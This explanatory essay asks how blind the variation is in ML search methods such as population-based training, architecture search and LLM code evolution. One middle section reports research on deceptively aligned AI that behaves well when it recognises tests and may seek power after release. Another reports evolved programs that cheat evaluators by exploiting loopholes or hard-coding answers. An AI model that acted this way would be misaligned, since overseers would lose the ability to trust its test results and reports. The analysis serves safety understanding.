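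A further problem with Simonton's formula is that it can measure a person's ignorance but can't show how far a search is directed. Simonton derived it from Sober's definition of directed mutation, in which a variant is more likely to appear because it is useful. But the formula depends on whether someone knows that the variant is useful. When that knowledge, v, is 0, sightedness is also 0, and Simonton says that any match between an idea's probability and its usefulness is then irrelevant, "no matter how perfect". If a program favors whichever direction has been reducing mistakes, and the engineer doesn't know this, v may be 0 and the search completely blind from the engineer's point of view, even though useful rates are more likely to appear because they are useful.

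Simonton's reply about competing variants is better. He points out, in a passage Gabora quotes, that Pablo Picasso kept his earlier sketches for *Guernica* and could choose among them later. Gabora answers that each sketch changed what Picasso was trying to achieve. Both could be true, because even if Picasso's standards changed while he drew, he could still have compared the finished sketches by the standards he held at the end. Gabora also concedes that selection criteria are always changing in biology, so some change in the criteria can't rule out selection.

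The psychologist Robert Sternberg raised a different objection, that Darwin's theory has no place for intention, which clearly matters in creative work. Simonton replies that blind search requires unusual determination because so many attempts fail. This is a fair answer, because people can intend to solve a problem without knowing which attempts will succeed.

The critics are right that people's guesses are usually directed, but directed guesses still need testing, as Simonton argues. Gabora asks how much of the improvement is due to selection, and the answer depends on the search.

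### Dividing the improvement

For an engineered search, one can estimate how much of the improvement comes from the variants it proposes and how much from the ones it keeps. In the learning-rate search, for example, the two starting rates led to mistakes on 14% and 9% of the photographs, an average of 11.5%. Adding the two new rates, with 11% and 8%, lowered the average to 10.5%. The program then kept the best two of the four, which averaged 8.5%. Of the total improvement of 3 percentage points, 1 came from proposing new rates and 2 came from dropping the worst two.

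In general, let A be the average score before the new variants arrive, B the average once they have joined the old ones, and C the average of those that the search keeps. Then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

where B − A is the contribution of proposal and C − B is the contribution of retention. Biologists make a similar division with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970.

One round is not enough to draw conclusions from, because the coins in the example were fair and so the contribution from proposal was luck. If both had landed the other way, the new rates would have been 0.06 and 0.0015, which might well have made the average worse. An engineer would need to repeat the round many times from the same starting rates and average the results. If most changes do harm, the average contribution of proposal will be negative, and retention will account for more than the whole improvement.

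To measure what the changes themselves add, the engineer should compare each variant with its own parent, because later variants start from better parents. Otherwise, the engineer would confuse the effects of past selection with those of present guidance, which is the mistake Kronfeldner finds in Stein and Lipton.

The division can also cover a whole search if the engineer runs it four ways. To remove guidance, the program makes changes without using any information about the task or earlier scores. To remove selection, it keeps variants at random, although a guided proposer may still see the scores. With invented figures, suppose that the search starts with 14% mistakes and that the average after 50 rounds is as follows:

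| | Keep variants at random | Keep the best variants |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided proposals | 14% | 10% |
| Guided proposals | 11% | 6% |

Guidance alone removes 3 percentage points and selection alone removes 4, but together they remove 8, perhaps because guidance works better on good parents. There is no obviously correct way to assign the extra point to one or the other, so it is better to report it separately.

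These runs show whether the proposals help, but not whether the program makes them because they are useful. A coin loaded towards doubling the rate would also help if the best rate happened to be high. To tell the difference, the engineer can switch to a task where low rates work better and give the program the same kinds of information about it. Directed proposals should shift towards lower rates, while the loaded coin will still favor higher ones.

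## Two views on trusting selection without understanding

Whether an improvement comes mostly from proposal or from retention, the engineer ends up with a candidate that scored well, often without knowing why. The researchers who build code-evolution systems see little harm in this as long as a program can check the result. Others, who worry about how trained AI systems will act in new situations, argue that selection establishes how a candidate behaves only under the conditions someone tested.

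### The argument from a sound evaluator

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a code-evolution system that Google DeepMind built for problems that are much easier to check than to solve.

One of their problems concerns the 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, and the task is to find the largest cap set. The paper puts the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which is far too large to try every possibility. FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members, larger than any known before.

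Checking it is easy because, for any two lists, exactly one third list would complete a forbidden trio. A program only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the collection. This proves that the 512 lists are a cap set, whether or not the language model's proposal came from sound reasoning.

It also doesn't matter that only 4 of 140 runs found the 512 lists. The gamblers in Dennett's swindle needed to know about the failed tips, because the correct ones mattered only as evidence that the swindler could predict the next match. The cap set is itself what the mathematicians wanted, and the evaluator tested exactly the property that defines it. In Campbell's terms, the vicarious selector here exactly matches what it stands for.

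Making a check exact can take care. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, to look for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. A program that works in decimals can produce a method that is only nearly right, which is no use to a mathematician. The evaluator therefore rounds every entry to the nearest whole or half number, so that a method with small numerical errors can't pass as a solution. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

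### Understanding the result afterwards

The builders of these systems value understanding, but they think it can come after selection. FunSearch evolves programs that generate a solution, and a few lines of code can be easier to read than a list of 200,000 vectors. When the researchers read one program, they noticed that it treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They then searched only for solutions with this kind of symmetry, which let them handle much larger cases. The first program had raised the known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and nobody needed to understand the program to accept that result. The symmetric search raised the limit to 2.2202.

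Some evolved programs are hard to read even after the search has finished. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that themselves search for a good construction within a fixed time. They accept that these programs are difficult to interpret, but write that the object a program finds "remains a well-defined mathematical entity for us to study". One such object inspired another paper by Terence Tao, a co-author.

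Engineering problems rarely allow such a complete check. At Google, AlphaEvolve produced a short function that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each job. No one can prove how much capacity it will save on next month's jobs. The team estimated this with a simulator, tried the function on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured the savings again after deployment. But the function only ranks machines that the scheduling system has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

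Novikov and colleagues also chose evolved code over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read the code, debug it and predict what it will do. When AlphaEvolve sped up some compiler-generated code, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The builders therefore use the score to judge how good a result is, but look for a stronger guarantee that it is correct.

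### The limits its defenders state

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. Google Cloud's user guide *Quantify the optimization target* says AlphaEvolve can't search for solutions to a problem if a person has to judge the quality of each one. FunSearch also worked best when the score showed degrees of progress and the researchers could supply most of the program, leaving one part to evolve.

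An automated evaluator may also have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the problem. One way this happened was that the evaluator checked a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all those points, but it is negative everywhere between them.

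Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably hard-coded the answer. The guide also recommends testing winning programs on data that the search did not use.

Finding these problems takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. So the argument from a sound evaluator still requires someone to understand the test, though not each candidate. That saves a lot of work when one test screens thousands of candidates.

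### The argument from untested behaviour

In his 2007 essay *An Alien God*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes evolution as a process with no foresight. Genes became common because they led to more copies of themselves in the conditions their carriers met. Calories were reliably scarce for our ancestors, so genes for liking sugar and fat spread. A human engineer might instead have designed taste buds that respond to what the body lacks, so that lettuce would taste delicious to someone short of vitamins.

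A second essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, points out that the same taste buds now lead people to eat chocolate until it harms them. Taste buds exist because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but they don't adjust when their effects change, just as a Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that selection for genetic fitness shaped human brains that went on to invent condoms, and that no human had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the 20th century.

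Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make a similar argument about AI. They define an optimizer as a system that searches among options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in without searching for anything, although the person who chose its design did search. But training might produce a neural network that is itself an optimizer. The base objective is then the one that training uses to select the network, and the mesa-objective is the one that the network pursues.

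If the network pursues its own objective perfectly, the relation between the two is

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's internal settings, π_θ for the behaviour they produce, E for an average over the training situations, and O for an objective. Training chooses θ by the first line, which doesn't include the mesa-objective, so the mesa-objective affects the choice only through the behaviour it produces in training.

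Their simplest example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent will go to a door, while the second will still navigate efficiently, but to a red object instead.

The inference doesn't depend on mazes, or even on the candidate having an objective:

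1. An evaluator scores what a candidate does on the inputs in the test. The mechanism behind this behaviour makes no difference to the score.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on all of those inputs.
3. Candidates with these mechanisms get the same score, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others.
4. They may behave differently on inputs outside the test.
5. A winning score therefore doesn't establish how the winner will behave there.

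A small example shows how many different behaviors can pass the same tests. Suppose a program has to answer yes or no based on ten facts, each true or false, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. If the evaluator tests 1,000 of them and a candidate gets every one right, there are still 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to answer the other 24, and only one is entirely correct. If the evaluator tests all 1,024, step 4 no longer applies and the argument fails.

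### How likely is the wrong mechanism?

The right program's chance of being found isn't necessarily one in 16.8 million, because a search doesn't draw from all possible programs with equal probability, and most of those 16.8 million would need some arbitrary pattern in the last 24 answers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that most optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because many wrong objectives fit the training data for each right one. This inference seems hasty, because the number of wrong objectives is weak evidence of how often training finds them. They themselves discuss one reason why, which is that training tends to produce simple solutions.

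But the simplest mechanism may not be the intended one. An agent might find it easier to detect red than to recognise a door. When several mechanisms score equally well, how the search generates candidates largely determines which one the engineer gets. Whether the variation is directed therefore matters for how far the engineer can trust the result, as well as for how quickly the search finds it.

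An engineer can often break a tie with a better test, for example by adding blue doors, but must first think of the difference to test, and some differences are easy to miss. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, in a setting where nothing else can. A system that pursues button presses and one that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward is for the light, but selection still can't separate the two systems because they behave identically. The engineer would have to disconnect the button in some trials to tell them apart.

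In a harder case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, a system has an objective of its own but does well in training because this helps it pursue that objective later. If the system can recognise tests, adding more of them may not reveal that objective, because it will behave well in those too.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, updates the argument to cover AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. It describes three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum reward in training. One AI might pursue reward itself. Another might have some long-term goal and cooperate to gain influence after its release. A third might have a collection of narrow habits, each suited to a part of its training. According to the essay, the second AI would probably seek power once released, whereas the third might keep behaving much as it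 did in training.

The essay also argues that the motivation developers intended may do worse than competing ones. If one of the tests for a coding task contains a mistake, an AI that writes the correct program loses reward to one that writes whatever passes the tests. Selection then favors the wrong mechanism, rather than just failing to distinguish it from the right one.

Selection isn't the only influence, however. The essay notes that earlier training on human text still shapes much of current models' behaviour, and that many models probably never try some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. Its follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI's own reflection could change its motivations, and might even be their main cause. These are good reasons not to predict an AI's motives from its reward alone, but they don't make a high score more informative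 about those motives. *From personas to intentions* makes the same point about safety testing, where training could improve a model's results without changing its underlying motivations.

### Is evolution a good guide to AI training?

The relevance of Yudkowsky's examples to AI is disputed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many areas at once while the methods for keeping them safe fail. Supporters of this prediction often appeal to human evolution. Pope replies that evolution, unlike AI training, works on two levels. Evolution changes genes, and each brain then learns from scratch. Pope estimates that a brain goes through about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but what it learns is lost at death unless it was passed on through culture. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts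 the network that people will use.

On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs rather than one trained system in two environments, because a modern brain learned its preferences in the modern world. We should then expect the two to behave differently, and the difference isn't evidence of what a trained network will do when its inputs change. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other carmakers can't learn anything from that.

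*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. It argues that being able to explain one episode in human history isn't a reason to stop citing evolution altogether. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't show that the two processes are alike in the relevant way.

Pope's distinction works better for some of Yudkowsky's examples than for others. People learn much of what they want from life, including how many children to have, so modern family size is weak evidence about trained networks. A liking for sugar seems to need much less learning. Genes that spread when calories were scarce still have their effect when calories are plentiful, which is closer to a trained system meeting new inputs. The follow-up essay on behavioral selection takes a middle position, still using inherited human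 motives as an illustration but attributing a huge amount of human motivation to culture.

The distinction also fits some engineering searches better than others. Architecture search can have the two levels that Pope describes, because it selects a design and each new network with that design may learn from scratch. Code evolution usually lacks these two levels, because the engineer keeps the same program that the evaluator scored.

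The five-step inference doesn't use evolution as a premise. Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison to evolution "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. If Pope is right, people should stop using human history to estimate how often selection produces the wrong mechanism. Even then, two candidates that behave alike in every test can still differ outside the tests.

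### Selecting an answer and selecting an agent

The two views conflict much less than they seem. Hubinger and colleagues have no reason to doubt the 512 lists, and the AlphaEvolve paper doesn't argue that a high score makes an agent safe. The disagreement depends on how much of the intended use the evaluator covers, which varies with what the search keeps.

| What the search keeps | What the evaluator covers | What people rely on | What can fill the gap |
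|---|---|---|---|
| A cap set | Every pair of lists | The same property | No gap |
| A construction for infinitely many primes | Some of the primes | All of them | A proof |
| A rule for scheduling jobs | Simulated past workloads | Future workloads | Limits on what the rule can do, and monitoring |
| An agent | The situations in its tests | Its conduct in new situations | Limits, monitoring and study of its mechanism, none of them exact |

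Georgiev and colleagues faced the second case when they looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in spaces where the coordinates are remainders after division by a prime number, and wanted constructions that would work for infinitely many primes. The evaluator could test only some of these primes, and only a proof could cover the rest. When a construction did well, an AI system called Deep Think tried to prove a formula for its size, and the researchers compared the formula with the sizes they had computed. Another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof for one construction into a form that a computer could check completely. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

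Which view applies can also depend on how a program is used. When AlphaEvolve evolves a search program that nobody understands, and that program finds a good construction, the mathematicians can keep the construction and discard the program without knowing how it would have done on another problem. If they keep the program to use on new problems, its score covers only the problems it has already been tested on, and the second view applies.

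The second problem is most serious for an agent. Its actions affect which situations it meets next, so it can create conditions that no one thought to test. Unlike a list of digits, it may also be able to tell a test from real use.

People can still use an agent they don't trust if they can check its answers. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the motives of the system that wrote it. But checking the proof doesn't show what else the agent did while producing it, such as copying files or contacting other computers. Even for evolved programs, Google Cloud advises users to reject code that contains certain commands, including those that give access to the operating system. Similarly, the scheduling function was safe to deploy because it could only rank machines that were already suitable. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that is useful because it chooses its own actions.

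## How blind are population-based training and architecture search?

Both methods mix blind steps with guided ones, so whether Campbell's model fits depends on the step. Population-based training changes training settings at random, but it updates its networks' weights by gradient descent, which calculates the direction of each change. Evolutionary architecture search changes designs at random, but only within a range that experts have defined.

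### One round of population-based training

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, but someone has to choose the settings that control the training, such as the learning rate. A common way to do this is random search, which trains many networks with randomly chosen fixed settings and keeps the best one. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed changing the settings while the networks train. One version of their method repeats these steps:

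1. Train all the networks in parallel for a while, each with its own settings.
2. Score each network and rank them.
3. Replace each network in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, including both its weights and its settings.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. Go back to step 1, continuing from the current weights.

In a made-up example, four networks that sort photographs each start a round by misclassifying 40% of the test photographs. The program replaces only the worst network.

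| Network | Learning rate | Mistakes after an hour | What the program does | Mistakes now | Next learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 22% | Keeps it | 22% | 0.010 |
| B | 0.004 | 25% | Keeps it | 25% | 0.004 |
| C | 0.020 | 28% | Keeps it | 28% | 0.020 |
| D | 0.001 | 36% | Replaces it with a copy of A | 22% | 0.012 |

Training lowered the average from 40% to 27.75%, and copying lowered it further to 24.25%. The random change from 0.010 to 0.012 has contributed nothing yet, because it only affects the next hour of training. If D is then ahead of A, the program may pass 0.012 on to other networks, though D could be ahead because it happened to see the photographs in a better order.

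In the 2017 experiments, population-based training usually beat random search with the same number of networks. It raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D games, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games.

### Which of the steps are blind

The random change of settings is undirected, because the program is equally likely to multiply a setting by 0.8 or 1.2, regardless of which would work better. The two factors pull settings slightly downwards, since one increase and one decrease leave 96% of the original value. But this pull is the same whatever the scores are, as with the coin loaded towards doubling. Starting from a winner's settings doesn't make the change directed either, because those settings reflect past selection and don't influence which factor the program chooses next.

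*Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) compared small changes like these with drawing a new value from the whole allowed range and found that small changes worked slightly better. Both are undirected, but a small change preserves more of what the search has already found.

The training between rankings is directed. It uses gradient descent, which repeats the update

θ ← θ − h × g

where θ stands for the weights, h is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If raising a weight would reduce the loss, the program raises it, and if lowering it would help, the program lowers it. This meets Sober's condition for directed variation, since the useful change is likelier because it is useful.

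The coupling is still partial, because the loss can differ from the score that decides which networks survive. In the translation experiments, for example, Jaderberg and colleagues ranked networks by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly. A step that reduces the loss may therefore leave the score unchanged or make it worse, so the step is blind in Campbell's later sense of "unjustified".

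*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the whole method as continuous training interrupted by occasional jumps. If θ* and h* are the weights and settings of a selected network, the network that replaces a weaker one gets

θ′ = θ*

h′ = h* + σξ

where ξ is a random change and σ sets its size. Only the settings have a random term. The program copies the weights exactly as training left them.

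### Inheriting what a network has learned

This copying departs from the Darwinian model, in which offspring inherit genes but not what their parents learned. Network D gets everything A learned in an hour of training, without repeating it. Jaderberg and colleagues list earlier algorithms of this kind as "Lamarckian", which here means that offspring inherit acquired traits, not that the environment induces useful ones. Copying weights doesn't affect whether the program multiplies the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2.

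Gabora's argument about ideas applies here. Because a network keeps what it learns, it can improve without selection, as all four did in the first hour. Selection then determines which network's learning the others build on.

Several experiments have tried to separate the benefit of copying weights from the benefit of finding better settings. On one DeepMind Lab level, random search with 20 networks scored 77.4. Copying and changing only the settings scored 44.2, copying only the weights scored 56.3, and doing both scored 87.5. On another level, copying only the weights did slightly better than the full method. Copying weights and changing settings interact, but four levels are too few to say how much each usually contributes.

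In a more recent test, described in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight language models by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the models' answers. They gave each group the same computing resources and ran the experiment twice, starting once from carefully tuned settings and once from poor ones. The table shows the average percentage of logic puzzles the models solved late in training.

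| Method | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying, with no changes to settings | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and random changes to settings | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With poor settings, copying added 29 percentage points and the random changes added another 6. With tuned settings, copying added about 2 points and the random changes added nothing. In the middle row, all eight models had the same settings throughout, so they differed only through chance events in training. Selection could still help by replacing models whose training had collapsed with copies of those that were doing well. So even directed training produces some undirected variation, and here that variation was enough for selection to produce most of the gain.

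Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found something similar with simulated robots. Copying weights from the luckier robots could improve the result even when every robot used the same fixed settings. They conclude that a "non-negligible share" of the gains from such methods comes from copying lucky results rather than finding better settings.

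An engineer who reuses the winning settings may therefore not get an equally good network. Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of one population into a single fixed set and trained eight new models with it. These did better than models with the original settings, but worse than the population itself. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) reports that replaying a whole schedule of changing settings can train new networks with little compute. For reinforcement learning, where training is less stable, it suggests using such methods to train weights rather than to find settings.

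### Why ranking favors short-term gains

Population-based training ranks networks by how well they do now, which may not predict how well they will do later. The learning rate is the standard example. A high rate lets the weights move far enough to find better solutions, while a low rate lets them settle into the nearest good one. Good schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of training and lower it near the end, even though lowering it earlier would usually improve the score at once.

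Suppose one network has a high learning rate and gets 20% of examples wrong today, but would eventually reach 8%. Another has a low learning rate and gets 17% wrong today, but would never get below 14%. The second network ranks higher, and copying its weights and settings over the first eliminates the network that would have become more accurate. Repeated copying also reduces variety. In two of the 2017 experiments, every final network descended from the same initial one.

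*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) compared original population-based training with hand-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks that followed a schedule found by population-based training classified 71.7% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 76.6% for networks that followed a hand-tuned schedule.

Their alternative, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into groups. Networks in a short-term group compete on current scores, as before. A network in a long-term group ranks highly if its weights improve quickly under the settings that the short-term group has found. To test this, a helper network copies the weights from the long-term group and those settings from the short-term group, then trains. If the helper overtakes the network whose settings it copied, that network copies the helper's weights. This raised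 accuracy to 76.5%. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better, which won't always be true.

*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020) describes another variant, PB2, which replaces the random changes with a statistical model that chooses the next settings. The model balances trying promising values against trying values whose effects are uncertain. Its choices are directed, because earlier scores influence them.

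However, PB2 doesn't seem to remove the short-term bias. Doulazmi and colleagues compared it with the original method and random search on five simulated robots, and both population-based methods fell behind random search in the long run. PB2 was at some disadvantage because its designers intended it for populations smaller than the 32 networks in this comparison. But the result makes sense, because a model that learns from short-term scores will direct the settings towards short-term gains.

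The original method can get almost completely stuck. On a walking robot, it scored 3,822 after 50 million training steps, ahead of random search at 3,309. After a billion steps it had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. It ended behind random search on four of the five robots. Random search never copies anything, so it can't discard a candidate that improves slowly at first. In another task, a humanoid robot can get stuck running on one leg, because almost any change to that gait makes it do worse at first.

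Doulazmi and colleagues address this by ranking different groups at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million. When a network from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group can copy both its weights and its settings. A slower group can copy only the weights from a faster one, which protects it from settings that may have won through short-term gains. With this method, the walking robot scored 9,545 after a billion steps, and it beat random search on all five robots.

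Xu and colleagues address a related problem, noisy scores. Their program can change only the models in the bottom quarter. If one of these is slightly behind the best model, the program keeps its weights and changes its settings, and if it is far behind, the program replaces it. The program also compares models after equal computing time, so that a model can't rank higher just because it has used more of it.

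They also tried letting an AI agent decide what to change, but found in early experiments that this was fragile and depended heavily on the prompt, so the changes to settings in their main experiments were as undirected as in 2017. Most later improvements to the method concern what the program keeps and when it decides.

### Regularized evolution

For architecture search, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a search space in which every network is a stack of small modules called cells. People had fixed how the cells fit together, and the search chose the operations inside them and how to connect those operations. It worked as follows:

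1. Create 100 random designs, train a network with each, and measure its accuracy on images held back from training.
2. Draw 25 of the 100 at random and make the most accurate one the parent. This is called a tournament.
3. Copy the parent's design and, in most cases, make one random change, either swapping an operation or reconnecting an input.
4. Train the new network from scratch and add it to the population.
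5. Remove the oldest network, however good it is, and return to step 2.

Changes to the design are undirected, since accuracy affects which designs become parents but not how they are changed. Inheritance is also closer to Darwin's model than in population-based training, because each network learns by gradient descent but passes on only its design. Its offspring have to learn from scratch.

Real and colleagues speculate that removing the oldest network helps guard against luck. Suppose a design usually reaches 93% accuracy and one training run happens to reach 94%. If the program removed only poor performers, this network could stay for the whole search and win many tournaments. With an age limit, it is soon removed, and its design can survive only through descendants that also train well. The program keeps a record of every network, so it doesn't lose the best one. The age limit also helped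 in an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty, which is consistent with this explanation.

Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, testing 20,000 designs per run. Each experiment ran on 450 graphics processors for about a week. The reinforcement-learning method trained a separate network to propose good designs, so its proposals were directed. Evolution improved faster at first and ended with similar accuracy, and both methods beat random search. Real and colleagues describe evolution as "random search plus selection", but inheritance matters too, because random search also keeps its best result but doesn't build new designs from it.

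### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started evolution with much less. Its search built whole learning algorithms from 65 basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number. Each algorithm had three parts, which set its starting values, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. In the main experiments, all three began empty. The search then randomly inserted or removed instructions, altered their details or replaced a whole part, and used the same tournament and age limit as before.

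Good algorithms are rare in this space. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship and programs could use only the necessary operations, about one random program in 10 million matched a standard hand-written method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. When the data came from a small neural network, random search found nothing, but evolution discovered a neural network and the code to train it by gradient descent.

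An undirected search had therefore produced a method of directed variation, which is how Campbell thought shortcuts arise. The researchers had helped by supplying the operations that such a network needs. But a later search chose from more operations and learned from real images, and its best algorithm also calculated gradients correctly. That algorithm distinguished pairs of image types with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network.

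AutoML-Zero also shows selection adapting the result to the task. All 30 searches produced a learning rate that fell over time when algorithms had 10 passes through their training data, but only 3 of 30 did when algorithms had 100. The program made its random edits the same way both times, so selection must explain the difference. In another test, 24 of 30 searches found an unusual way of setting the learning rate, and the researchers didn't know why it helped.

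### Why random search came so close

In 2019 several studies questioned how much the more elaborate methods of architecture search added. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search that stops training unpromising designs early. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method. On a language task the two were almost equal. DARTS, another leading method, did better than this baseline. But when all the designs shared one set of weights, so that scoring each one took much less computation, random search matched DARTS on CIFAR-10 and beat it on the language task.

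In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) found that leading search methods performed about as well, on average, as choosing designs at random. They also found that sharing weights among designs distorted the ranking so badly that it no longer reflected the designs' true performance. So part of the problem was the evaluator, because selection can't improve a search if the scores don't identify the better designs.

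These comparisons use two baselines, random sampling and random search. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains that random sampling draws one design and returns it, while random search draws many, scores them and keeps the best. Random sampling therefore has variation but no selection, random search adds one round of selection, and evolution adds inheritance, so later designs can build on earlier ones.

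Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with the average random design from each method's own search space, using five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the average random design.

They then trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS uses. All scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10, with an average of 97.03%. The best was only about half a percentage point above average, and retraining the same design from a different random start could change its accuracy by up to 0.39 points. Changing the training procedure changed accuracy by more than 3 points. Even replacing the available operations with deliberately worse ones lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the hand-designed arrangement mattered more than the choices left to the search.

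A simple formula shows why this makes random search hard to beat. If a fraction q of designs is good enough, the chance that n random draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one design in 20 is good enough, 60 random draws give a 95% chance of finding one. In the easiest AutoML-Zero task, where one in 10 million is good enough, the same chance takes about 30 million draws. Inheritance can improve on random search much more in the second case, provided that partly successful programs lead towards better ones.

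Before these searches began, human designers had used their knowledge to rule out most poor designs. In Campbell's terms, that knowledge served as a vicarious selector. By Gabora's argument, a good result is then due mostly to the bias this knowledge introduced, not to the selection that followed. The draws are still undirected, because the current scores don't influence them. But if engineers revise the search space after seeing which designs score well, and they count as part of the search, the variation becomes directed.

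AutoML-Zero reduced this human influence but didn't remove it. For instance, its algorithms handled one example at a time, so the search couldn't find techniques that work on batches of examples.

Searching can still be worthwhile despite the 2019 results. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested larger and harder search spaces, and found realistic tasks on which efficient search methods did substantially better than random search. But random search is still a serious competitor. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that it often matches or beats more structured methods on the same computing budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared regularized evolution with random search in a single search space, and each won on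 three tasks. The paper's explanation is again that the space probably contains many strong designs.

Some newer systems add a language model. In an experiment with *LM-Searcher* (2025), a language model chose which designs to try from a pool of candidates, half from random search and half from an evolutionary algorithm. It chose more of the random designs at first, then more of the evolved ones after roughly 50 to 100 trials. The language model acts here as a vicarious selector, because it screens designs before anyone trains them. The candidates came from undirected changes, but only those the model selected as likely to work reached the evaluator. Whether this counts as directed variation depends on whether the screening is considered part of producing variants or part of selecting them.

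## How blind is code evolution with language models?

The language model in LM-Searcher only chooses among designs that other methods have generated. In code evolution, the model writes the candidates itself, and the variation is directed because the prompt usually describes the task and shows how earlier candidates scored. Code evolution is therefore blind only in Campbell's later sense of "unjustified", because nobody knows whether a change will work until the evaluator has run it. Systems differ a good deal in how strongly the test influences the variants.

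### One cycle

Suppose an engineer needs a rule for packing boxes. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, each has to go into a box before the next arrives, and the aim is to use few boxes. The engineer supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator that packs thousands of test items and counts the boxes. The starting program might use "best fit", which puts each item in the fullest box that still has room. One cycle could then go like this, with invented figures:

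1. Choose parents. The system draws programs from an archive, favoring high scores. Say it draws best fit, which needs 4% more boxes than the ideal, and a variant that needs 5% more.
2. Build a prompt from the task description, both programs, their scores and any feedback from the evaluator.
3. Ask the language model for a change. It might rewrite a few lines so that the rule avoids leaving gaps too small for any item.
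4. Run the evaluator on the new program. It now needs 3% more boxes than the ideal.
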